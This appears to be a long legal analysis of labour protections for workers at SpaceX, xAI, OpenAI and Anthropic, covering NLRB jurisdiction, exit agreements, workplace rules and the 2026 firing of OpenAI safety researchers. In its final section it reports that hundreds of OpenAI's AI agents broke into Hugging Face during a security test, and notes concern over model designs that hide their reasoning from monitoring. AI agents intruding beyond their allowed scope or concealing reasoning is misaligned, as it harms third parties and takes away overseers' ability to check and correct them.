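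The engineers argued that Congress had never extended the Act to space travel, and that SpaceX was not a common carrier, a business that offers transport to the public at large, because it served only "hand-picked customers". The National Mediation Board rejected both arguments in *53 NMB No. 8*, an opinion of 14 January 2026. Rockets pass through the same airspace as airliners on their way to orbit, and the agency had brought helicopter companies under the Act in 1957 although its drafters had not planned for them. SpaceX advertises its launches, publishes prices for shared ones and invites enquiries by email, so the agency thought it offered its services to the public even though few people can afford them. The agency also found that SpaceX carries mail under a government contract, because it takes letters and packages to astronauts on the International Space Station for NASA.

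The mail argument is weak, but the carrier argument has some precedent. As the agency pointed out, an airline can serve a small or specialised market and still be a common carrier. It is harder to say whether a company that mainly designs and builds rockets should count as an airline because it also flies them. Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026) notes that Boeing, which builds aircraft, comes under the NLRB.

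On 6 February 2026 Danielle Pierce, an NLRB regional director, dismissed the engineers' charges because the agency "lacks jurisdiction over the Employer". The General Counsel's office had already dropped the severance case in December. In June the Fifth Circuit dismissed SpaceX's appeal in its first suit because the charges behind it no longer existed (Mealey's, *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026)).

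One agency gave an advisory opinion that SpaceX falls under the Railway Labor Act, and an official at another agency followed it, but no court has held that the Act covers SpaceX. The effect on the engineers was still the same as a ruling against them, and neither the Board's members nor a judge ever decided whether the NLRA protected their letter.

The change of statute weakens protection for protest. The Railway Labor Act protects employees who organise or join a union, but it has no equivalent of the NLRA's clause on concerted activity for "mutual aid or protection". Workers without a union who write a letter or walk out for an afternoon therefore have little legal protection. The Act provides no General Counsel to prosecute cases, so an employee who claims retaliation for union activity generally has to sue. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Mediation Board's Memo Shifts SpaceX's Labor Landscape*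 (2026), the Act also makes striking much harder, because Congress passed it to prevent repeated rail stoppages.

### What this means for staff at xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, at about the time Pierce dismissed the charges (Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*). xAI's employees now work for a group whose main company, SpaceX, the NLRB treats as an airline.

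The mediation agency's opinion does not settle the position of xAI's employees. It never mentions xAI, and its conclusion covers SpaceX and its employees "involved in space transportation operations". A footnote discusses a 1963 case in which an appeals court refused to apply the Railway Labor Act to Pan American staff who maintained a nuclear research station, because their work had nothing to do with the airline's flights. The eight engineers had never claimed that their jobs were unconnected with transport, but a researcher who trains language models could easily make that claim.

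Her position may also depend on who employs her. If xAI remains a separate subsidiary, then under the mediation agency's usual test the statute covers its staff only if they do work that airline employees traditionally do and a carrier owns or controls xAI. Training a chatbot should fail the first part. If SpaceX employs her directly, the company can point to the statute's text, which covers any person who "performs any work as an employee" of a carrier. Pierce's letter would also help the company, because it disclaims jurisdiction over the employer as a whole.

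The NLRA probably still covers staff who work only on AI. But a researcher fired over a walkout would probably have to argue that it covers her before anyone considered her dismissal, and in the engineers' case the referral alone took almost eight months. State-law claims avoid this problem because they do not depend on which federal labour statute applies. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued in a California court, claiming that the company had fired him for repeatedly warning about safety and bias in Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

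### A Board that could not decide cases

Even if the engineers' case had not stalled, the Board would have lacked the quorum to rule on it, which is three of its five members. On 27 January 2025 President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member, leaving two. A judge ordered her reinstatement in March, but on 22 May the Supreme Court let the President keep her out while her case continued (The Washington Times (2025)). In August the term of Marvin Kaplan, a Republican, ran out, leaving David Prouty, a Democrat and former union lawyer, as the only member.

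During those months, regional offices still investigated charges and administrative law judges held hearings. But an employer that lost before a judge could appeal to a Board that had no power to decide the appeal, so a fired worker could win before the judge and still wait indefinitely to get her job back. The Board regained its quorum after the Senate confirmed two Republican members, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, on 18 December 2025. The Senate also confirmed Crystal Carey as General Counsel that day.

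The Supreme Court then settled most of the argument about removal on 29 June 2026, when it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and held that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts named the Federal Reserve and certain courts as examples of bodies that may be different, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Proskauer thinks the reasoning strongly suggests that the NLRA's similar limit on removal will also fall.

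If it does, a President who dislikes how the Board treats a particular company or kind of protest can replace the members who decide its cases. The decision could also weaken the argument that SpaceX used to stop the Board. An employer cannot complain that members are shielded from the President once he can remove them freely, and the NLRA has a clause that preserves the rest of the statute if a court strikes down one part. The question of the administrative law judges would have to be resolved separately, because they have a protection that *Slaughter* did not address.

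On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed James Macy, a Republican who had represented employers for four decades, and gave Prouty a second term. Wiessner reports that it approved them in a bloc of more than 70 nominees, by 51 votes to 47. Macy took office on 17 August for a term that ends in August 2030. Republicans have held a majority since January, and Macy gave them the third vote they traditionally need to overturn a precedent. NT Lakis, a law firm, expects the party to keep all three seats until the end of 2027. One seat is vacant.

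### *Lion Elastomers* and the General Counsel's list

The *Lion Elastomers* ruling of 23 September 2026, which restored the 2020 standard for misconduct during protected activity, was the Board's third in the same dispute. In the first, the Board found that the company had unlawfully threatened, disciplined and dismissed an employee for union activity. The Board then changed the legal test in another case, *General Motors* (2020), and an appeals court sent *Lion Elastomers* back for it to consider the new test. In 2023 a Democratic majority used the case to overrule *General Motors*. The Fifth Circuit threw out that decision in 2024 as a "bait-and-switch", because the company had had no chance to argue whether the test should change.

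The older tests varied with the setting. For behaviour on a picket line, a company could refuse to take back a striker only if she had made a threat or a physical confrontation was likely. *General Motors* replaced all of these tests with the *Wright Line* test.

The majority presented the new decision as a statement of existing law, reasoning that the 2023 ruling "did not survive judicial vacatur" and so *General Motors* had been the governing precedent all along. When one appeals court disagrees with the Board, the Board normally keeps to its own view of the law in the rest of the country, a practice called nonacquiescence. Prouty dissented, arguing that the majority's approach "swallows nonacquiescence whole". His objection has force, since the Fifth Circuit faulted how the Board had acted in 2023 and did not hold that the older tests were wrong.

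Law firms report the vote differently. One note in the National Law Review gives it as 3–1, and another, National Law Review (2026), as 2–1 with two of President Trump's appointees in the majority. The Board had four members by then, so 3–1 fits a decision by the full Board and 2–1 fits a panel of three. If the majority had only two members, claiming to recognise a precedent rather than overturn one would also have spared them the need for a third vote.

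The practical effect on people who walk out depends on how their employer usually handles incivility. A company whose engineers regularly insult each other in internal chat without consequences will struggle to prove that it would have fired someone for calling a vice president a liar during a protest. This will be much easier to prove for a company with a strict civility policy and records of enforcing it. The decision sent the *Lion Elastomers* employee's case back to a judge for another hearing.

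Carey's memorandum GC 26-04 lists the 2023 ruling among the precedents she wants the Board to reconsider. She can ask the Board to overturn one of them when a pending case raises it. According to Jackson Lewis' *Top Five Labor Law Developments For September 2026* (2026), she did so in September with a 2023 rule on union recognition. Under that rule, an employer whose staff claim majority support for a union must promptly recognise it or ask for an election. She wants employers to be free to refuse and leave the union to seek an election. If the Board agreed, tech workers who wanted to turn a successful walkout into a union would face a slower route.

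*Miller Plastic*, also on her list, matters more to someone who has just proposed a walkout. *McLaren Macomb*, on severance agreements, and *Stericycle*, on workplace rules, are also likely targets. *Lion Elastomers* appears to have been the only important reversal by late November 2026.

Two other September rulings help employers without changing any precedent on protest. The Board held that a company need not give a union privileged investigation reports by its outside lawyers, which could include reports on why it fired a protester. The Seventh Circuit refused to order an employer to resume bargaining with a union while its case was pending. It said that a general loss of support for the union was not irreparable harm, and that the Board's delay weighed against an order. Fired organisers often make a similar argument, that their absence will frighten colleagues, when the Board seeks their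 temporary reinstatement.

### California and New York try to step in

The NLRB's loss of its quorum prompted two states to offer private-sector workers another place to take their complaints. Each already had a Public Employment Relations Board, which handles labour disputes in state and local government. In September 2025 New York gave its board power over private employers as well, unless the NLRB obtained a court order asserting its own authority. California's AB 288, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, was to take effect on 1 January 2026. It would have let workers turn to the state board if they lost NLRA coverage, or if the NLRB had in effect given up its jurisdiction, for example because it had no quorum or took too long. The California board could also have imposed civil penalties, which the NLRB cannot.

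Both laws conflict with the Supreme Court's rule in *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959) that states may not regulate conduct that the NLRA even arguably protects or forbids. The Court reasoned that Congress wanted one agency to develop one national labour law. A worker fired for joining a walkout is the standard example of a case reserved for the NLRB.

Supporters of the state laws argue that this reasoning assumes a working NLRB. If no federal agency can decide a worker's case, they say, a state decision does not disrupt national policy, and without a state decision she has no remedy. *Guss v. Utah Labor Relations Board* (1957) makes that argument difficult. The NLRB had declined a case against a small employer, and Utah's board took it. The Supreme Court ruled that the state had no power to act, and accepted that this left a "no-man's-land" where workers had no agency to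 turn to. In 1959 Congress let states take disputes that the NLRB declines, but only if it declines them because their effect on commerce is too small. That exception cannot cover Amazon or an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The NLRB sued New York in September 2025 and California in October. Amazon also sued after a union asked New York's board to act on the firing of a union officer at a Staten Island warehouse. In late November a federal judge in Brooklyn blocked the state board from hearing that case, and a month later a federal judge in Sacramento blocked AB 288's main provisions. Both orders were preliminary, but neither state is known to have regained the blocked powers. The return of the NLRB's quorum has also weakened the states' best argument, although it has not made the agency quick to act or sympathetic to new kinds of protest.

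States have much more freedom to enforce their own laws against discrimination and harassment. The fired SpaceX engineers also sued SpaceX and Musk under California law for sexual harassment and retaliation. The company tried to force the case into private arbitration, lost, and appealed in December 2025. It lost the appeal in November 2026, probably because of the 2022 statute on harassment claims (Santiago, 2026, *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers' harassment case into arbitration*). That suit is the engineers' remaining chance of a hearing, more than four years after they were fired.

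## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements: what contracts can forbid

Like the severance terms behind SpaceX's second lawsuit, many exit agreements give a departing worker something of value in return for a promise to keep quiet. The best-known example in the AI industry came to light in May 2024. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and telling them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. It withdrew the terms within a week. Federal labour law limits what employers can put in employment contracts, severance agreements and staff handbooks, but it leaves them considerable freedom to stop people talking about products.

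### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, in stages. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper 2024), published by Vox on 17 May, reported that the company's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising it for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who broke it or declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

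Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. *The New York Times* later put the equity he stood to lose at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

Vox published a second report on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A termination letter told people to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". California requires employers to give people at least five business days to get legal advice on such agreements, so seven days was close to the legal minimum.

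After one former employee hired a lawyer, the company changed its threat. It said that if he did not sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales that a private company runs so that staff can turn shares into cash. He would have kept his equity but might never have been able to sell it.

The documents that set up OpenAI's equity holding company also let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", cut the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. The exit agreement affected only people who were leaving, but this clause could also have frightened current employees who were thinking of organising a walkout.

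### The retraction

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then showed that he had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023, and that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter containing the 60-day threat. Altman's account may be true, since executives do sign long corporate documents without reading every clause. That explanation fits Kwon less well, because his letter made the threat in plain language. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault.

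OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing terms, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes OpenAI's message telling former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity. OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers, saying that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change.

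### The right-to-warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. They asked companies to:

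1. drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested pay;
2. set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
3. support open criticism, so long as it protects trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

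The fourth request would be the hardest for a company to accept. Saunders, a signatory, tries to limit it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He separates trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions or safety measures that give no competitive advantage.

Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* reported OpenAI's reply that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". Some sympathetic readers were disappointed by the letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called the company reckless but gave few details. In *The Open Letter*, the computer scientist Hammond urged them to speak out and accept the financial consequences, which was easier to say from a university post. OpenAI's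 retraction covered criticism but not confidentiality, so a signatory who published internal details could still have faced a lawsuit.

The letter was about AI risk, but its first request concerned contracts and pay, which are ordinary terms of employment. If OpenAI had fired one of the letter's anonymous signatories, she would have had a better claim under the NLRA than the Google engineers who petitioned against border contracts. Likewise, staff who walked out to demand the right to talk about a dangerous model would have a better claim than staff who walked out to demand that the company shelve it, because they would be seeking a change in their own contracts.

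In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They said the agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI said its policies protected such disclosures. The SEC is not known to have taken any action against the company.

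### Anthropic's agreements, and both companies' terms now

That summer, users of the forum LessWrong reported that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, had also used non-disparagement terms that people could not talk about. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in July that the company had put such terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since June, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against former staff who wanted to raise safety concerns.

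In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. No non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing the clause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so anyone relying on the promise should check the current text. Read literally, the 2024 promise would not free a former employee to criticise Anthropic's pay or its handling of harassment, although the NLRA protects most staff on those subjects.

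OpenAI's position is harder to establish. In August 2024 Altman said that in May the company had voided its non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. According to the National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), OpenAI used to pay staff in "profit participation units", restructured in October 2025 and moved to ordinary restricted stock units in January 2026. The leaked documents dealt with the old units. OpenAI does not appear to have published the terms of the new stock or its present exit agreement, so its 2024 statements remain the best public evidence.

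### Can an employment contract forbid a walkout?

An employer cannot use individual contracts to make employees covered by the NLRA give up the right to strike. The main authority is *National Licorice Co. v. NLRB* (1940). After a strike, the company dealt with a committee it had encouraged and had employees sign individual contracts giving up the right to strike and to demand a union agreement. The Supreme Court held that employers cannot escape the Act by "inducing their workmen to agree" not to demand what it requires.

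If an AI company's offer letters included a promise never to join a work stoppage, the promise would be void, and asking for it would be an unfair labour practice. Tying the promise to a bonus or stock grant would not easily get round this. Supervisors have no Section 7 rights, so *National Licorice* would not protect a team lead who counts as a supervisor and had signed such a promise.

Most union contracts include a promise not to strike, which individual workers cannot make on their own. A union can make it because the workers chose the union to bargain for them, and it normally gets something in return, such as arbitration of grievances and a rule that the employer needs good cause for dismissal. In *Mastro Plastics* (1956), the Supreme Court held that a general no-strike clause does not cover strikes against an employer's serious unfair labour practices. Even so, engineers with a union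 contract may have less freedom to stage a short walkout than engineers without one.

The majority's reasoning in *Epic Systems*, the 2018 ruling that allowed compulsory individual arbitration, does not extend to strikes. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the phrase "other concerted activities" protects things employees "just do" for themselves in the workplace, as opposed to procedures in a courtroom, and walking out is one of those things. Employers might still argue that the five-to-four ruling weakened *National Licorice*, on which Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent partly relied.

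The decision still hurts people who organise. If a company fires fifteen engineers after a walkout, no private agreement can take away their right to file charges with the Board. But if they also have state-law claims, they may each have to arbitrate those separately and in private.

### Can severance terms silence staff?

The leading case is *McLaren Macomb* (2023). During the pandemic, a Michigan hospital permanently furloughed eleven employees and offered them severance pay if they promised not to disparage it or reveal the terms of the agreement. The Board held that offering terms this broad was unlawful, even if nobody signed or the hospital never enforced them. Carlton Fields' *NLRB New Rule Affects How All Employers Should Approach Severance Agreements* quotes the Board's view that employees' public statements about the workplace are "central" to their rights. The Board also objected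 to the confidentiality clause because it would stop a former employee from discussing the offer with colleagues who might soon face the same choice.

Under this rule, OpenAI's exit agreement was very probably unlawful as applied to staff who were not supervisors or managers. *McLaren* had been the law for 15 months when Vox published its report. There is no known Board case about the agreement.

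The previous test, from *Baylor University Medical Center* (2020), was easier on employers. It generally allowed an agreement if the employer did not offer it in coercive circumstances. According to the Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, the administrative law judge had cleared the hospital's terms under that test because signing was voluntary and did not affect "previously accrued benefits". OpenAI's terms would have had trouble even under that test, because they threatened a benefit that people had already earned.

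In September 2024 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, enforced the Board's order against the hospital based on the particular circumstances of the case. It did not decide whether the Board was right to abandon *Baylor*.

*McLaren* has survived the change of administration so far. In *Prime Communications*, decided on 7 April 2026, the Board applied it because there was no three-member majority to overturn it (Franczek, *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*, 2026). The Board found the agreement's confidentiality clause too broad. The clause required the employee to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement secret from everyone but a spouse, tax adviser or lawyer (Thompson Coburn, 2026). OpenAI's secrecy clause was very similar.

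A month earlier, a judge had ruled against Valley Radiology, a medical practice, over comparable terms, according to CDF Labor Law's *Non-Disparagement Severance Clause Restrictions Persist In The Second Trump Administration, For Now* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) reports that Carey has asked the Board to overrule *McLaren* in that case.

In her brief, the NLRB General Counsel objects that *McLaren* treats vague wording as an explicit waiver of rights. Yet she concludes that the non-disparagement term in dispute would also be unlawful under her own test, and that only the confidentiality term should stand. If the Board agrees, a clause like OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism might still fail, while a clause that kept the agreement secret would be easier to defend. That would be an odd result, because people who must keep an agreement secret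 can hardly contest its terms.

Employers can already write narrower bans on criticism. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) cites since-withdrawn 2023 guidance that a ban limited to maliciously false statements about the employer may be lawful. A company could also try to forbid only criticism of its models' safety and expressly allow discussion of pay, hours and treatment at work. This would restrict AI researchers on the subject they care about most, but it would be easier to defend under the NLRA than a ban on all criticism. So OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary promises matter more than *McLaren* to someone who wants to warn about a model.

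### Can workplace rules?

A handbook rule affects a walkout more directly than a severance agreement does, because it applies to people while they still work at the company. Under the current test, from *Stericycle* (August 2023), a rule is presumptively unlawful if an employee who depends on her job and wants to act with colleagues could reasonably read it as forbidding that. The employer can rebut this by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial interest and that a narrower rule would not work. The NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules* says the previous standard allowed overbroad rules that discouraged employees from using their rights.

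A rule against discussing "internal company matters" with outsiders would probably be unlawful because it would cover staffing and pay, but a company could probably forbid workers to disclose source code, unreleased models and customer data.

In August 2026 SHRM, an association of human resources managers, reported that Carey was asking the Board to overturn *Stericycle* in a case about Honeywell. Lawyers disagree about how soon that might happen. Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB* expects the Board to reverse nearly all the decisions on her list. Legal 500's *NLRB Returns To Mixed-Motive Standard For Punishment Of Employee Misconduct* (2026) is more cautious, because the Board restored the older misconduct standard in September mostly on procedural grounds. Enforcement may weaken before any reversal, since Fisher Phillips (2026) reports that the General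 Counsel has told regional offices to concentrate on core cases and not to expand charges in borderline ones.

A rule that expressly bans staff from discussing pay is unlawful under any version of the test. A dispute over AI workers shows how an employer can come close to such a rule. In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union accused GlobalLogic, a contractor that managed about 1,800 people who rated and trained Google's AI products, of banning talk about wages on its internal forums while allowing other non-work topics. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that the rule followed a worker's survey about pay and conditions, and that the company then fired him. In a recording the union shared, a manager encouraged staff to share memes but called money and days off "more of a one-on-one thing".

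If the union's account is right, GlobalLogic's mistake was to single out wages. Employers have more freedom to restrict all non-work use of their own systems. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports that the Board recently upheld a Tesla rule on using company technology at a New York plant where staff were organising. Staff who plan a walkout are therefore safer using their own phones and accounts.

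### Trade secrets and working conditions

Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Companies can also protect less valuable confidential information by contract. Neither trade secret law nor a contract lets an employer treat working conditions as confidential.

| Information | Position under the NLRA |
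|---|---|
| Model weights, source code, training methods | Trade secrets; disclosure is unprotected |
| Unpublished test results or capabilities of a new model | Usually confidential, even if they reveal a danger |
| An unannounced release date | Usually confidential |
| An employee's own pay, hours, workload and discipline | She may discuss them with colleagues, unions and the press |
| How many people are on her team, and how many have left | Usually free to discuss if she knows it from ordinary work |
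| Colleagues' pay, if they told her | Free to discuss |
| Colleagues' pay, if she copied it from restricted personnel files | Probably unprotected |

Some facts belong to both categories. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Researchers need computing power to do their jobs, so a complaint about a shortage is close to a complaint about broken tools. The exact size and configuration of the company's computing cluster would be a different matter, but employees can usually make the complaint without that detail.

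The NLRA therefore protects talk about the people who test a model much better than talk about what their tests found. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that for now AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Whistleblower laws make some exceptions, mostly for reports to particular officials.

### When criticising the product loses protection

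Employees can lose protection even if they reveal no secrets. In *Jefferson Standard*, the disloyalty case that the New York hospital cited against its nurses, technicians picketing a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, during a contract dispute distributed a handbill that attacked the station's programmes as poor and out of date and asked whether Charlotte was a "second-class city". The handbill didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals and wrote that there was "no more elemental cause" for firing someone than disloyalty.

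For years employees could reasonably read the case as a warning to mention the labour dispute, but *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017) showed that this is not always enough. Workers at a group of Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minnesota wanted paid sick leave. They put up posters showing two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one, and told customers that the difference was impossible to see. The company fired six of the organisers. The Board ruled for them, but the full Eighth Circuit reversed its decision on the firings. The court held that a sharp public attack on a product's quality can lose protection even when it is connected with a labour dispute and the workers have no malicious motive.

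The D.C. Circuit gave workers more protection in *DirecTV v. NLRB* (2016). Technicians who installed satellite television had told a Florida news programme that managers wanted them to mislead customers into connecting their receivers to a phone line, and docked their pay when too few customers did. The broadcast was at least as embarrassing to the company as the sandwich poster, but the court upheld the Board's finding that the technicians were protected, because the same policy covered what they told customers and what they were paid.

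An employer that loses before the Board can appeal in any circuit where it does business, or in the D.C. Circuit. Nearly every large technology company does business in Minnesota, which is in the Eighth Circuit, so that circuit's rule could apply even to organisers in California.

The *MikLin* reasoning is particularly risky for AI staff because safety is part of the quality of an AI product. Calling a model dangerous is a much more serious charge than warning that sandwiches may carry a cold, and a company could easily show that the charge was likely to lose it customers.

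### Two leaflets

Suppose six people who test models at an AI company plan a two-hour walkout before a release. One of them drafts this leaflet:

> We test new models. Since spring our team has shrunk from eleven people to six, and most of us now work weekends. Two of us have had warnings for missing deadlines. We are walking out from 1 to 3 p.m. on Thursday to ask for four more testers and an end to these warnings.

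A colleague prefers a blunter version:

> Don't trust the model this company is about to launch. It failed 14 of 60 internal security tests, and management is releasing it anyway. Join us outside on Thursday, and cancel your subscription until they call off the launch.

The first leaflet is about as legally safe as a leaflet can be. Staffing, weekend work and discipline are working conditions, the company can grant both demands, and the testers know every fact from their own jobs. They should check the numbers, because the law doesn't protect knowingly or recklessly false statements. If the company fired them for handing out the leaflet, they would have a strong case.

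The second leaflet has at least three faults: it discloses confidential test results, does not mention anyone's working conditions, and asks customers to stop paying. The company could fire the workers who wrote it and sue them for breaching their confidentiality agreements. The NLRA would not protect the leaflet even if its figures were accurate and its warning mattered far more to the public than weekend work.

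The testers may feel that the first version leaves out the point. They could add "we no longer have time to run every test properly", which is still about workload and follows the reasoning of *DirecTV*. But that sentence also implies that the product may be unsafe, so they would run some risk of losing as the sandwich makers did. They could reduce that risk by giving the leaflet to colleagues rather than customers. Asking for enough time to finish their own tests would be safer than asking the company to cancel the launch.

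### Why a threat to equity works even when it is unlawful

Cancelling a worker's vested equity because she joined a protected walkout would almost certainly break the NLRA. In *Great Dane Trailers* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that denied strikers vacation pay they had already earned but gave it to employees who worked during the strike. Even an organiser who knows this from a good lawyer might decide not to take the risk.

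OpenAI employees hold a lot of equity. Sabah's *OpenAI’de her çalışana 1.5 milyon dolar*, a Turkish report on figures in *The Wall Street Journal*, puts average stock pay at about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees. Reuters' *OpenAI Earmarks $50B for Employee Stock Grant* (2026) relays a report that staff already held $80 billion in vested equity, though Reuters could not verify it.

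An engineer with $3 million in vested stock might think there is only a 5% chance that the company could take it. Her expected loss is $150,000, but most people would rather lose that amount for certain than run a 5% risk of losing nearly everything they own. If she wins at the Board after several years, she gets her losses back but nothing extra for the wait. She can avoid the risk by staying at work, and the two-hour protest would go ahead without her. If everyone on her team makes the same calculation, the walkout shrinks to a few people, and the risk to each of them grows.

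The company can discourage organising without cancelling any stock, because employees can turn private stock into cash only when it lets them. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. An organiser who fears being left out of the next sale has a reason to keep quiet even if nobody has threatened her. A dismissed employee normally loses her unvested stock under the ordinary terms of the grant, and if she was dismissed for an unprotected walkout, she has no claim to get it back.

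OpenAI's secrecy clause made the threat more effective because former staff who had negotiated better terms or found a good lawyer could not safely tell the next person. Within days of Vox publishing the documents, the company dropped a provision that had been in its papers since 2019. Current employees can ask the company to promise in the stock plan that it will never cancel vested equity or block its sale because of criticism or a work stoppage. Because this demand concerns pay, the Act would protect a walkout in support of it.

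## OpenAI's 2026 dismissals and the whistleblower laws

OpenAI's 2024 promises were about criticism by former employees. Around the start of October 2026, it fired three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after investigating how they had dealt with outsiders and sensitive information. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling such information, and the three call this a pretext. None of them had stopped work. They had taken milder steps, such as warning executives and talking to outside evaluators, and it is unclear whether any law protected those steps.

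### The leak inquiry

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, conduct a limited inquiry. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

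The researchers were also worried about AI model designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Current models write out their reasoning step by step, which lets people check what they are doing and why. Staff at several companies discussed the new designs during the summer. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid them, and Balesni posted it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised it.

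Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, traces the dismissals to a leak. On 1 September the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to *The Information*.

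A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October, but the *Journal* first reported the news that day, so the meetings may have been slightly earlier.

### Two accounts

OpenAI has kept to the same general explanation and has never given details. It first said, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In its statement of 9 October, reprinted in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it referred to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that they had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work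 with an outside evaluation group.

The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put none of it in writing. Korbak was told he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, its IT staff never acted on her request to remove that access, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. She also said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

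On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they acted "within the working norms of the time" and dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They deny being the source of the leak and say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to keep letting its researchers talk to the rest of the field.

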